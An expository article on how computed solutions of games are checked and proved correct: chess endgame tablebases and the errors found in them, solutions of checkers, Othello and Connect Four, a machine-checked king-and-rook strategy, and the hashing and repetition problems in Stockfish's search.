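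As an example, emarzion solved the bear game, which dates from the Roman Empire. Three hunters try to surround a bear on a board shaped like a wheel, and the bear can only try to avoid capture. Visitors to a web page can look up positions or play against the table. In actual play, the bear usually wins if it avoids capture for a fixed number of moves, but the model has no such limit, so a bear that escapes forever gets a draw.

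Chess would be much harder. The generator builds one table for all the positions of a game, while chess programmers divide the work by the pieces on the board, exploit symmetry and use compact representations. Even with these techniques, emarzion doubts that the approach could handle more than four pieces, the number at which Hurd stopped in 2005.

Unverified tables are much larger than verified ones. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the seven-piece tables took five months of work with two machines, one of which had 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory. Lichess' *Op1*, a partial set for eight pieces, takes up 63 tebibytes.

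Proving the generator correct is most useful when there are many tables to build, since each run takes no more computation than an ordinary program. To get a Coq theorem about the output of a particular run, someone must also perform that run inside Coq. Hurd's method produces a theorem about every endgame it solves, but it involves the proof assistant in every calculation.

### Checking the answer instead

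An unverified program can also find the answer, and then only the program that checks it needs to be proved correct. *Two-Colour Zig-Zag Numberlink on Rectangles* (2026), a study of a path puzzle in the proof assistant Lean, calls this "Checked search instead of verified search" and uses it for some of its cases.

An endgame table would suit this approach because a checker can test each entry separately. A checkmate must have distance 0, and a stalemate must count as a draw. Every other position must satisfy the rule from the lecture, under which its distance is one more than the minimum among the positions that can follow if White is to move, and one more than the maximum if Black is. Only one assignment of distances meets these conditions. Each White move in a claimed win reduces the distance by at least one, so a cycle of positions can't justify a false win. Induction on the true distance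 shows that the table can't miss a win either. Nalimov's consistency test may have worked similarly. Turning such a test into a proof would require verifying the checker and its move generator against the rules of chess. Nobody seems to have done this for large chess tables.

In another game, the square achievement game, two players take turns claiming cells on a square grid, and the first to hold the four corners of an upright square wins. Sean Reid proved in Lean that the first player can force a win exactly when the board has at least five rows (*The square achievement game on n × n boards*, 2026).

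For the 5 × 5 board, an unverified solver searched about 179 million positions and produced a table of moves. A verified checker then followed the table against every possible reply in 1.5 seconds. The check is much smaller than the search because it needs only one half of the proof behind the leaf count in the introduction, the half that considers one move for the winner and every reply. This shows that the first player wins but not how fast, and the smallest number of moves remains an open question. Hurd's results include both halves.

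On boards with six or more rows, the first player can follow a fixed rule. From the third move on, each of that player's moves either wins or threatens to win, so the opponent has a free choice only twice. Lean checked the rule on boards with up to 17 rows and on one with 23, where the opponent has 277,728 possible pairs of free replies. Reid then proved that play on any larger board corresponds to play on the board with 23 rows. The theorem therefore covers infinitely many boards, which a finite table cannot do.

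Lean's kernel checked the proof that the checkers are sound, but running the checkers in the kernel would have been too slow. Reid had Lean compile them and accept their results, which adds the compiler and the runtime system to the trusted base. Lean records every such step as an extra assumption that a user can list, much like Hurd's "HOL+BDD". *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), a study of a trading card game, takes the same approach. A Python program proposes mixtures of strategies, and compiled Lean code checks that no single response beats them.

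The three approaches leave different parts unchecked:

| | Hurd | emarzion | Reid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that finds the wins | may contain errors | proved correct | may contain errors |
| Main calculation outside the kernel | BuDDy's diagrams | the generator in OCaml | the compiled checkers |
| What the theorem covers | every position of an endgame | every table for a suitable game | the empty board of each size |

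All three still depend on a correct statement of the rules. Reid's statement is a few dozen lines long and much easier to read through than the laws of chess.

Some proofs need no large calculation. *The transversal achievement game on a square grid* (2026) gives the winning strategy through a general argument. The AI system Aristotle helped write the argument in Lean, and Lean's kernel checked the result.

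For some games, even the form of a certificate (extra output that a simple checker can confirm) is unclear. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) presents a solver for small Go boards under a rule that forbids repeating any earlier board position, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole game so far. A certificate would have to contain these game histories, and how to encode them is an open problem. Hurd could leave the history out because repetition in chess leads at most to a draw, which never helps the side trying to force mate.

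### Chess in Lean

Lean users have begun to formalise chess, but none of their projects comes close to Hurd's tables. Lau (2019) asked in the forum thread *chess* whether one could prove that a position is mate in three. In the same thread, Chris Hughes wished for endgame proofs that do not rely on brute force.

The package *Chess in Lean 4*, listed on Reservoir, proves forced wins, though it is described as incomplete. Its example is a mate in two named after the nineteenth-century champion Paul Morphy. The user draws the position with text characters and moves the queen to b8. Lean then works through Black's legal replies, of which there is only one, and the user completes the proof by moving the rook to d8. The user can also ask the chess program Stockfish for a move. The proof doesn't depend on Stockfish being right, because Lean accepts the theorem only if the moves force mate.

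This works well for short combinations but not for a table with millions of positions. In the thread *Chess-like games and Lean?*, started by Cīrulis (2025), Vlad Tsyrklevich suggests first writing a move generator that one can prove theorems about. The next step would be a fast generator that stores the board as bits, with a proof that it always produces the same moves as the first. Hurd connected his two versions of the rules in the same way.

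## Errors found in computed solutions of games

Most of the endgame tables that players and programs use come from generators that nobody has proved correct. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* collects the errors that had been found in such tables. It follows a table through three phases: modelling the game and writing the program, running the program, and other people and programs using the results.

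### Wrong models of the game

FEG, an endgame table generator by De Koning, found no wins for White in KNNK (king and two knights against king), although Hurd's tables include 1,232 immediate mates for White. In endgames where the longest win is a mate in one, FEG failed to record the positions in which a player is already checkmated. White's mating moves lead to these positions, so FEG did not count them as wins.

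The bug affected seven four-piece and 35 five-piece tables. Marc Bourzutschky had used FEG to build many six-piece tables before he spotted it. Larger tables can inherit such an error through captures. For example, if a knight takes Black's last pawn and gives mate, the generator looks up the new position in the KNNK table, which wrongly lists it as a draw. According to Leslie-Hurd, other FEG tables let rooks, bishops and queens jump over pawns.

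In 1999 Wirth used a program called RetroEngine, which assumed that the winner always makes the capture that ends a phase of play. Some of Wirth's depths were therefore one ply too large, presumably because the phase ends a ply earlier when the loser captures. In 1987 Van den Herik and colleagues built a six-piece table without tables for all the smaller endgames it could lead to. They wrote rules to replace the missing tables and warned readers about this. After another author found faults in the results, they published corrected statistics.

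A fast algorithm that Wu and Beal published in 2001 has the same stopping problem that forced Hurd to continue for 16 rounds. It brings in the results of smaller endgames late, so it must run for a minimum number of rounds even if a round finds nothing new.

An ordinary word can cause the same kind of error. In the late 1970s a British computer company defined a processor instruction as "loop while predicate is TRUE". In the north of England, where the company was making the processor, "while" commonly means "until", which reverses the instruction's meaning. Haworth was one of the few people who noticed in time.

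### Faults during the computation

For this phase, the survey relies mainly on the team behind Chinook, a University of Alberta program that plays checkers, the form of draughts common in Britain and North America. In 2001 the team began to extend its endgame databases from eight pieces to ten. *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, 2004) describes 18 months of computing that covered 13 trillion positions.

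During that time they dealt with a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash, network errors and operator mistakes. They compared a checksum of every file before and after copying it over the network, and at least once a month the two did not match. They also added a checksum to each block of 1,024 bytes, which exposed a subtle bug in the program and some read failures that the operating system had not reported. Parts of the table still occasionally failed the final check although the logs showed no error.

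The tables also became too large for the program's 32-bit numbers, which can distinguish only about 4.3 billion positions. The largest single part of the tables had 104 billion. When the team converted the program to 64 bits, they overlooked places where C compilers automatically convert a 64-bit number to 32 bits, which can lose part of it, usually without a warning. Judging by the team's own description, this was a programming error, because the C language permits such conversions, although Hurd and Haworth count it as a compiler error.

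Nalimov's statistics had a similar problem. For a while, his counts of draws left out multiples of 2³², so a table with 5,000,000,000 draws would have appeared to have 705,032,704.

### Correct tables, misread

Ken Thompson's 1986 table for queen and pawn against queen is correct only if no pawn promotes to a piece other than a queen. Thompson stated this restriction, but another researcher, Stiller, later found an apparent error in the table that was due to it. Thompson also counted depths for positions with White to move as one move less than is now usual. John Nunn almost carried this difference into the second edition of his book on pawnless endings, which would have made its depths wrong by one throughout.

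Programs can misread tables too. Some tables give the distance to mate, and others give the distance to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth give an example of a chess engine mistaking the second kind for the first. White has a king on a1 and a queen on d7, Black has a king on a5 and a rook on g4, and White can take the rook. The engine gives check on f5 instead. Mate is still several moves away after the capture, but the capture is only one move away after the check, so the engine treats the check as the faster win. Black moves the king, the engine finds another such check, and soon the positions repeat.

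Nalimov's format uses either one or two bytes for each position, and the program that reads a file cannot detect which. Someone has to configure it, and sometimes people did so incorrectly, which made the program read nonsense from an undamaged file. Because of faulty access code of this general kind, the draughts program Kingsrow lost a drawn game at the 2002 World Computer-Checkers Championship, and with it any chance of the title. Formats also change as tables grow. The Syzygy chess tables needed wider entries for seven pieces because, according to Lichess, 8 bits could no longer hold the largest distances.

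An early table by Komissarchik for queen and pawn against queen contained mistakes, but it still helped the grandmaster David Bronstein win an adjourned game in 1975.

Hurd and Haworth recommend that every file list which endgame it covers, what its numbers measure and how many bytes each entry takes, so that programs can check these details before using the file. They also want authors to supply a file signature and explain how they produced and tested the data.

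### Why the usual checks missed errors

Nalimov's consistency test found some faulty tables, but it shared 80 per cent of its code with the generator. If the shared code had omitted promotions to a knight, for instance, the generator would have left out these moves and the test would not have detected the error. Nobody had found an error in Nalimov's published tables when Hurd and Haworth wrote, and Hurd's verified results agree with them for the small endgames he covered.

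Nalimov's and Wirth's counts of mutual zugzwangs agree, but comparing them could not have revealed Wirth's depth errors, because whether a position is a mutual zugzwang depends on its outcome, not on the length of the win.

The Chinook team spent about 40 per cent of its computing time on verification, checking each new part of the table for consistency with itself and with the earlier tables. Yet its older tables had passed every check despite containing a few thousand wrong positions. The error was discovered only in 2001, when Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice independently calculated the eight-piece tables and their results differed from Chinook's for positions with seven pieces. Hurd and Haworth write that the comparison found errors on both sides, but Schaeffer and colleagues, whom they cite, report errors only in Chinook's tables.

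A table that records only wins, losses and draws, as Chinook's did, can be consistent but wrong. Suppose White's only move in position X leads to Y, and Black's only move in Y leads back to X. Play never ends, so both positions are draws. If the table lists both as wins for White, a consistency check finds no error, because the only move from each position leads to another listed win for White. Recording distances to a win would expose the mistake, as it does in a chess table. Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how their wrong entries arose, so this is only one possibility.

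Trice and Dodgen (2004), in *The 7-Piece Perfect Play Lookup Database for the Game of Checkers*, claim that their verification routine "virtually guarantees" correct wins, losses and draws. They have better grounds for this claim than the Chinook team would have had, because their table records the number of plies to the end of the game. The routine could still miss a mistake about the rules if the generator contained the same mistake.

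Independent calculation is the better test, but it requires someone willing to compare results. The Chinook team twice offered to exchange results with another group working on the nine-piece tables, but the group declined. Schaeffer and colleagues say in their paper that they do not know whether the new tables are correct.

Comparing two programs' totals can reveal an error only if both programs count the same things. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a programmer who posts as syzygy counts 3,211,734,620 legal positions with king, queen and rook on each side, while another programmer had counted 3,239,241,501. Their totals generally agree for four pieces against two but not for three against three. The two programs might count mirror images differently, in which case neither is wrong.

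### Which errors a proof would have caught

Hurd and Haworth do not say which of these errors a proof would have prevented. The table below is an analysis based on their descriptions and those of Schaeffer and colleagues. It assumes a proof that the generator's source code produces correct results, including depths, under the full rules of the game.

| Error | What would catch it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
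| Missing mates in KNNK | proof of the generator | The table lacks wins that follow from the rules. |
| Pieces jumping over pawns | proof of the generator | The program allows moves that the rules forbid. |
| Depths one ply too large | proof of the generator | The stated depth is not the true one. |
| Invented rules for missing tables | proof of the generator | The proof needs true values for the smaller endgames. |
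| 64-bit numbers cut to 32 bits | proof that extends to the compiled program | A proof about ideal integers would miss the loss. |
| One-byte and two-byte entries confused | verified file format and access code | The generator wrote a correct file. |
| Kingsrow's lost game | verified file format and access code | The data was sound and the access code was not. |
| One kind of distance read as another | verified file format and access code | The file has to say what its numbers mean. |
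| Faulty processor, memory or disk | no proof about the program | Every such proof assumes that the hardware works. |
| Thompson's depths misunderstood | no proof about the program | A person misread a correct number. |

Some of these assignments are debatable. A proof about the source code would be enough to rule out the 64-bit error if it followed C's rules for numbers exactly. Ruling out a true compiler error, such as the one the survey describes, would require a verified compiler.

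Whether Thompson's missing promotions count as an error depends on the specification. Thompson left these moves out on purpose. A proof for the full laws of chess would have failed, while a proof for the reduced rules would have succeeded but would not have helped a reader who didn't know about the restriction. The same applies to castling, which all the tables in the survey exclude. These tables therefore cannot solve a 1967 chess problem, cited by Hurd and Haworth, in which White draws by castling.

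Chinook's few thousand wrong positions do not appear in the table because their cause is unknown. A proof about the program could have exposed a bug, but not a memory fault.

A proof would also miss some real bugs. *endgame table generation* (syzygy, 2026) describes one in the Syzygy generator. If a position has both a mating move and a winning pawn move, the generator stores "win in one", although it could have left the entry open for the compression program to fill in. The proof would still succeed because users get the right answer.

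### How the large solutions were checked

Errors in a table matter more when an argument about a whole game relies on it. A game is weakly solved when its result from the starting position and a strategy that achieves it are known. It is strongly solved when the result of every position that can arise is known.

*Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) announced a weak solution of checkers, in which perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team used tables for all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces and searched forward from the start of the game until they reached them. The stored tree has about ten million positions, each of which stands for a further search of roughly ten million. The complete tree would have taken tens of terabytes, so the team kept only the top. Following a line beyond the stored part requires the program to search again for about two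 minutes.

The team checked all results for consistency and had some of the computations verified independently. They also compared the main lines with human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis. They argue that a wrong result 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the value of the game.

That argument is convincing for a single random fault, but a bug can make many positions wrong in the same way, as FEG's did. The argument also supports the result better than it supports the strategy. If a position at the end of one line of the strategy is really lost, the opponent can steer towards it and beat the strategy. The game may still be a draw, because the player may have had a better move earlier. Schaeffer told the journalist Kenneth Chang that the result was "a computational proof" and "certainly not a formal mathematical proof".

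*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello, too, is a draw. Takizawa chose 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove the draw. To confirm the predictions, Takizawa used a modified version of the Othello program Edax to solve 1,505,367,525 positions with 36 empty squares. The program examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all.

Takizawa concedes that processor or memory faults could have caused errors but considers the results "nearly indisputable", because most of the calculation ran on computers whose memory detects and corrects faults. Takizawa also argues that an error would be very unlikely to change the final result, and that anyone who found one could repeat the calculation with the published program.

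Unlike a hardware fault, a bug in Edax would probably produce the same wrong value if the program were run again. Edax combines alpha-beta with a transposition table, like the program for which Wesselink and colleagues found their counterexample, although a search to the end of the game avoids the depth limit that caused the error in that program. Takizawa's two changes to Edax concern efficiency and should not affect its answers, but the paper does not prove this. Since the data is public, a random sample of the 1.5 billion positions could be solved again with a different Othello program, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

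The solution of Connect Four has the best independent support. Players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to get four in a row wins. James Allen and Victor Allis solved the game separately in 1988, within about two weeks of each other, and John Tromp later used alpha-beta search to find the result of every position after eight plies. Böck used binary decision diagrams, as Hurd had for chess, to produce an 89.6-gigabyte table in 47 hours (*Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, 2025).

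Böck's counts of possible positions match Tromp's. This comparison tests the rules and the moves but not the classification into wins, draws and losses. To check the classification, Böck compared the numbers of won, drawn and lost positions with those in an earlier partial solution by Edelkamp and colleagues, and they agreed. An alpha-beta search also confirmed that the first player wins in 41 plies, taking 9.2 seconds with the table and 128 seconds without it. Later research does not necessarily check the results again. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), for example, takes the public Connect Four tables as given and uses them to measure how large a certificate for the game would be.

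No machine-checked proof seems to exist for any of the three solutions. Connect Four would be the easiest place to start. Every move adds a disc, so positions cannot repeat, and false wins that depend on a cycle are impossible. A table that is consistent at every position under the correct rules must therefore be right, even without distances. A verified checker could confirm consistency one ply at a time, but the diagrams for ply 27 alone have over 1.1 billion nodes, more than the decision-diagram library created in all of Hurd's chess calculations.

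## A proved strategy for king and rook against king

Endgame tables are of little use to a person at the board. King and rook against king has 175,168 legal positions with White to move, too many to memorise. Chess books instead teach a method in which the rook confines the black king to part of the board and the white king helps shrink that area until Black is in checkmate. In *Proving Correctness of Strategies in the AL1 Assertional Language*, Bratko (1978) turned this method into an exact strategy and proved on paper that it wins. In *Proving correctness of a KRK chess endgame strategy*, Marić, Janičić and Maliković (2015) proved a close variant correct in Isabelle.

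A strategy here is a list of rules that gives White either one move or a choice of a few acceptable moves in every position. White never has to look more than three plies ahead to apply the rules.

### The rules

Maliković, Čubrilo and Janičić (2012), in *Formalization of a Strategy for the KRK Chess Endgame*, summarise Bratko's version as five steps, each tried only if the earlier ones fail. White first looks for mate within two moves, then tries to shrink the black king's area, then to bring up the white king, then to make a harmless waiting move. Finally, White looks for a way to put the rook between the kings, which could take a search of five plies.

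The version in Janičić, Marić and Maliković (2018), *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains*, has two rules for single rook moves in place of that last search. White uses the first rule in this list that applies:

| Rule | White's move | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| mate | give checkmate | 1,512 |
| ready to mate | make a move that forces mate on the next one | 4,676 |
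| squeeze | move the rook so that the black king has less room | 116,504 |
| approach | move the king closer to the critical square | 16,180 |
| keep room | wait with the king, without moving it further from the rook | 3,344 |
| rook home | put the rook on a file or rank next to the white king's | 32,520 |
| rook safe | move the rook to safety at an edge of the board | 432 |

The counts add up to 175,168, so White always has a rule to follow.

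The *room* is the width plus the height of the rectangle in which the rook confines the black king. With the rook on e5 and the black king on g7, the rectangle runs from f6 to h8, and the room is 3 + 3 = 6. If the black king is on the same file or rank as the rook, it can step to either side, and the room counts as 15. The *critical square* is the square next to the rook in the direction of the black king, which is f6 in this example.

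Most of the rules have conditions. After a squeeze, the rook must still separate the kings, with its file or rank strictly between theirs. It must not be *exposed*, that is, placed where the black king can attack it before the white king can defend it. The move must also not cause stalemate. For example, with the white king on f6 and the black king on h8, a rook move to g7 reduces the room to 2, the smallest possible value, but stalemates Black.

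### Why the strategy wins

The theorem is that if White follows the rules from any of these positions, the game ends in checkmate whatever Black replies. The proof must rule out three failures: losing the rook, giving stalemate, and playing on forever. The conditions on the rules prevent stalemate, and a lemma establishes that Black can never capture the rook after White makes a move that follows the rules.

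To show that the game ends, Janičić and colleagues measure progress with two numbers. One is the room, and the other is the distance from the white king to the critical square, counted in files plus ranks. The room takes priority, so a smaller room is progress even if the distance grows. Here is a short example, starting with the white king on d4, the rook on e5 and the black king on g7:

| White | Rule | Black's reply | Room | Distance |
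|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting position | | | 6 | 4 |
| rook to f5 | squeeze | king to g6 | 5 | 5 |
| king to e5 | approach | king to g7 | 5 | 3 |
| rook to f6 | squeeze | | 4 | 4 |

Both squeezes increase the distance because they move the critical square, but they also reduce the room. Black attacks the rook after the first squeeze, and the white king arrives just in time to defend it.

A waiting move makes no progress, because a move that brought the king closer to the critical square would count as an approach. The progress lemma therefore covers three moves at a time. If the room is greater than 3 and White makes three moves by the squeeze, approach and keep-room rules, then either the room shrinks, or it stays the same and the distance shrinks. Since the room and the distance are whole numbers, compared in that order, the pair cannot keep decreasing forever.

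Two more lemmas complete the argument. First, the rook-home and rook-safe rules apply only in White's first three moves, so they can't keep undoing the progress. Second, once the room is 3 or less, White can make at most three more squeezing, approaching or waiting moves before a mating rule applies.

The proof shows that White mates eventually but gives only a poor bound on the number of moves. The room has 11 possible values (4 to 14) and the distance has 15 (0 to 14), which would allow a game of about 500 moves. Janičić and colleagues got a much better bound from a C program that works backwards from checkmate through all the positions. If White always makes the tightest squeeze, mate comes within 33 moves. The program took five seconds to run, and the part that did this analysis took half a day to write. The program also exposed some bugs in their first implementation of the strategy.

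The bound matters because the formal model, like Hurd's, omits the fifty-move rule. This endgame can begin only with a capture or a promotion, and either restarts the fifty-move count, so a player who follows the strategy from the beginning will checkmate before reaching the limit.

### A condition missing from the paper proof

According to Niblett's *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (1982), Bratko's proof relies on five lemmas and resembles Robert Floyd's method for proving programs correct. Each piece of advice has goals that hold in the new position once White has carried it out. These goals serve as a postcondition from which the next step of the argument can start.

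Niblett also devised a way to check the lemmas by computer, working backwards from the goals as a table generator works backwards from checkmate. Running Bratko's program from every position could have taken a month on the machine available, at an average of 30 seconds a move.

Janičić and colleagues followed Bratko in looking for a condition that holds once White has the rook in place and that every later move preserves, until White is ready to mate. Bratko had identified these requirements for the start of that phase:

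- The rook is not exposed.
- The rook separates the kings.
- The room is greater than 2.

They found that a fourth requirement was necessary, that Black must not be in check. For example, all three of Bratko's requirements hold when the white king is on f6, the rook on g7 and the black king on h7, with Black to move. The white king guards the rook, the rook's file lies between the kings, and the room counts as 15 because the black king is on the rook's rank. But Black can move to h8, which reduces the room to 2. Every white king move then either gives stalemate or abandons the rook, so White has to move the rook and let the black king out again.

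The full condition also allows positions where the rook does not separate the kings but the three pieces form an L, as with the white king on d4, the rook on e4 and the black king on d6.

The gap in the proof doesn't mean that Bratko's strategy ever failed to win. The extra requirement is easy to overlook in a pen-and-paper proof because the room is large exactly when Black is in check.

### What Isabelle did and what Z3 did

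In the Isabelle development, people wrote the definitions and the overall argument, and the automatic prover Z3 proved the lemmas about short sequences of moves. Z3 is good at linear arithmetic, which covers addition and comparison of whole numbers but not multiplication of one variable by another. Linear arithmetic suits chessboard coordinates well because two squares are on the same file if their first coordinates are equal, and a king moves by changing each coordinate by at most one.

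Some notions had to change to fit, including the size of the room. Bratko measured it by the number of squares, width times height. Replacing this with the sum of width and height avoids the multiplication, and the sum still shrinks when White squeezes the room.

Statements such as "White has no mating move" caused more trouble, because they concern every possible move. Isabelle unfolds them into separate conditions, one for each move of the king or rook. The largest resulting formula in the 2015 proof had more than 67,000 elementary parts.

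Z3 could not do the whole proof, because combining the lemmas requires induction over games of any length. Maliković and Janičić (2013) had already proved similar lemmas by translating them into propositional logic, but their tool could not express that step. Isabelle can express it, and trying to combine the lemmas there led the researchers to improve some of them.

The Isabelle files also contain more than one version of the rules of chess. The general version follows Hurd's. The version for this endgame has only three pieces, so a rook attacks the black king if they are in line and the white king is not between them. That definition would be wrong in ordinary chess, where a knight could block the line. The researchers therefore proved that the general and endgame versions agree in every position of this endgame, as Hurd did for his two versions. To understand what the theorem means, a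 reader needs to study only the general rules and the definition of winning.

A third version, in pure arithmetic, is for Z3. The researchers translated the lemmas into it by hand, but Isabelle also checks the translation, so a mistake there could not produce a false theorem.

Isabelle can either accept Z3's answers without checking, which makes Z3 part of the trusted base, as BuDDy was for Hurd, or have Z3 produce a proof and check every step in its own kernel. The 2015 development, about 12,000 lines of Isabelle text, took around 8 minutes of processor time to run with unchecked answers and 29 minutes with checked ones.

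The choice of lemmas affected proof time as much as the choice of tool. In the propositional version, the lemma that restricts the rook-home and rook-safe rules to the first three moves took 218 seconds to prove. Janičić and colleagues replaced it with several smaller lemmas that stated the preserved condition explicitly, and these together took less than 10 seconds. The smaller lemmas are also more explanatory, but people have to find them, and the researchers consider human effort a greater burden than computing time.

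### Boards of any size

The later work proves the strategy for every square board with at least four rows. The C program checks one board size at a time, so no finite number of runs could cover every size. Its running time also grows from 5 seconds for 8 rows to 847 seconds for 16.

The obstacle was that stating "no squeeze is possible" would need a condition for every possible rook move, and a rook has 1,998 moves on a board with 1,000 rows. Janičić and colleagues noticed that if any squeeze is possible, then so is one of just 16 candidates, whose squares can be calculated from the positions of the pieces. This doesn't help on the ordinary board, where the rook has only 14 moves, but it keeps the formula the same size on larger boards and allows the number of rows to be a variable in the arithmetic. Proving the six lemmas with Z3 then took 136 seconds without checking its proofs and 2,202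 seconds with checking.

In some positions on small boards (four or five rows), none of the seven rules gave White a move, so the researchers relaxed one condition and added an eighth rule.

Such gaps can also undermine a proof. Under the paper's inductive definition, a position is winning if every strategy move, followed by every legal reply, leads to a winning position. Read literally, this includes any position in which the strategy has no move, just as a careless definition of Hurd's sets would have counted stalemates as wins. A complete proof must therefore also establish that some rule always applies.

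The general theorem also shows that the strategy can need 55 moves on a board with 12 rows. White still wins in the model, which has no fifty-move rule, but a defender who could claim a draw after fifty moves might escape.

### Winning, winning quickly and having a won position

The strategy can take about twice as long as necessary, 33 moves compared with 16 in Hurd's verified tables. The theorem doesn't guarantee a fast win, and it even covers players who choose any legal squeeze instead of the tightest one, because Janičić and colleagues proved it for every choice that the rules allow. They found this easier than proving it directly for one fixed choice, and then only had to show that the fixed choice obeys the rules.

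Max Bramer, who wrote some of the early endgame programs, distinguished three standards of play. In Niblett's account, play is *value-preserving* if it never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, *correct* if it actually achieves the result, and *optimal* if it does so as fast as possible. *Testing Correctness of Strategies in Game-Playing Programs* (Bramer, 1979) uses king and rook against king as the example of a strategy refined until it was fully correct.

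Value-preserving play may never win, because White could move the rook back and forth at a safe distance from the black king while every position remained a win for White. In the king and pawn against king endgame, Bramer encountered this difference between preserving a win and achieving it. A value-preserving program with 19 classes of positions was incorrect. The corrected program needed 20 classes, and an optimal one had 38.

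This theorem differs from the proofs of alpha-beta in the same way. Suppose a verified search follows every line to the end and scores a win as 1 and a draw as 0. It returns the true minimax value, 1, for every position in this endgame with White to move. But most safe rook moves also lead to positions worth 1, and a program that picks any of them is only value-preserving. It could move the rook back and forth forever even though every search result was correct. Scores that include the distance to mate would solve this, but the search might then have to look 31 plies ahead. The strategy needs to look only three plies ahead because its proof already covers the rest of the game.

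However, someone has to invent the strategy before it can be proved, and this soon becomes hard. Niblett examined Bratko's advice for defending with king and knight against king and rook, an endgame that has 1.4 million legal positions with White to move. The first two versions of the advice contained errors. The proof method doesn't carry over easily either, because a defender trying to draw has no checkmate to approach and so no obvious measure of progress.

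## A tournament chess engine and the assumptions of the proofs

Tournament engines use the same alpha-beta search as the verified programs, but nobody seems to have proved one correct. Stockfish, a free, open-source engine, has won most editions of the Top Chess Engine Championship. It combines alpha-beta with a depth limit and a transposition table, so the theorem that most closely matches it is the one Wesselink and colleagues proved in Dafny.

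That theorem assumes that the table can distinguish any two game trees. It also assumes that the search considers every legal move down to the required depth, except those that alpha-beta or a stored result makes unnecessary, and that a single search runs to completion without interference. Stockfish violates all of these assumptions, some of them deliberately because doing so makes it play better.

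### The same position with a different past

A chess player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so the value of a position depends partly on the positions before it. Engines usually score a position as a draw the first time it repeats within the line they are examining, because if both players were content to repeat once, they would presumably do so again.

This causes trouble when the program stores the result. In the following tree, which adapts an example by Kishimoto and Müller (2004), in *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem*, a win for the maximiser is worth 1 and a draw 0:

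```
A (max)
├── B (min)
│   ├── E (max)
│   │   ├── H (min): the only move leads to E
│   │   └── G: win, 1
│   └── D: draw, 0
└── C (min)
    └── F (max)
        └── H (min): the only move leads to E
```

The program first goes from A through B and E to H. The only move from H leads back to E, which has already occurred, so the program stores a draw for H. It then finds the win at G and stores a win for E. The minimiser avoids E by choosing D, so B is worth 0.

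Next, the program goes through C and F and reaches H again. The required depth is the same as before, so it accepts the stored draw and gives F, C and A the value 0. But the minimiser's only move from H leads to E, which has not occurred on this path, so there is no repetition and the maximiser wins at G. The true value of A is therefore 1. The table already contains the win for E, but the search stops at the entry for H, one move before E.

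Programmers call this the graph-history interaction problem, which Andrew Palay described in 1983. The opposite error is also possible. A table may list a position as a win because of a move to position Y, but if Y has already occurred on the current path, the move only repeats Y.

In the Dafny model, the two occurrences of H get separate table entries because the trees below them differ. An engine can't do this, because it would have to build the tree before the lookup, and the lookup is meant to avoid that work. An engine could include the path in the key, but this can greatly enlarge the search. According to Kishimoto and Müller, an earlier program that stored a separate entry for each path needed searches over 1,000 times larger to solve Go on a 4 × 4 board.

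Their own solution stores most results only once. If the program proves a win or a loss without meeting a repetition, the result holds on every path and goes into an ordinary entry. If it met a repetition, it stores the result with a 64-bit code for the path. The code combines a random number for each move and the ply at which the player made it, so the same moves in a different order get a different code.

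When the program reaches the position by another path, it tests the stored result before using it by replaying the moves that justified it, against every reply, and checking whether they still work. In the example, the stored result for H is that the maximiser cannot win. The replay through C and F reaches E, where the move to G now refutes it, so the program searches H again and finds the win. A replay usually takes much less computation than a new search because the program already has one good move for each position where it needs one.

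Kishimoto and Müller state a theorem that neither kind of error can affect a win or loss proved in this way. *A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search* (2005) proves it on paper for a different search algorithm, df-pn, and they say that the proof carries over to alpha-beta with some modifications. The proof requires the table to keep every proven result, and it was an open question which of these a program could safely delete. The theorem doesn't cover estimated values, which may still be wrong. Most of the numbers in a chess engine's table are estimates, so the theorem would protect only a small part of it.

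These errors occur in practice. In checkers, an alpha-beta program that ignored the problem solved 111 test positions and wrongly reported 8 of them as not winning. In Go, it gave the right result for all 132 positions it solved, but three of its proofs were faulty. Checking the paths increased the number of positions searched by 2.5 per cent in Go and not at all in checkers. During the checkers tests, the program replayed stored results 22,536 times and found 14,418 faulty entries, so most faulty entries never affected the final answer.

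A single wrong stored result matters more in a claim to have solved a game than in a tournament. Both researchers later joined the team that solved checkers, and Müller's web page on *The Graph History Interaction (GHI) Problem* lists that solution as a related publication. Stockfish only partly works around the problem, by not ending a search with a stored result when a draw under the fifty-move rule is close.

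In some engines, earlier positions affect the search even before one of them repeats. An algorithm by van Kervinck (2013) detects one ply in advance that a player can return to an earlier position, so even a search that stops at this point can take a draw by repetition into account. In the proofs, however, the value of a leaf cannot depend on the route to it.

### Different positions with the same key

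Engines identify a position by a number called a hash key. The usual method, invented by Albert Zobrist, assigns a random 64-bit number to each kind of piece on each square and combines the numbers for all the pieces on the board. A move adds or removes only a few of these numbers, so the program can update the key quickly. But chess has far more than 2⁶⁴ positions, so some must share a key.

With full 64-bit keys, false matches would be rare. A new position matches a given entry with probability 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the table holds a billion entries and the program looks up ten million new positions a second, it should find a false match about once every half-hour.

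Stockfish saves memory by storing only 16 bits of the key. In the Stockfish code, each entry takes ten bytes, and the rest of the entry holds the depth, the value, the best move and other data. The full key determines which group of three entries the program examines, and the 16 stored bits must distinguish the positions within the group. If the table is full, a new position has a 3 in 65,536 chance of matching one of the three entries by accident, or about once in 22,000 lookups. At ten million lookups a second, that is more than 450 false matches every second.

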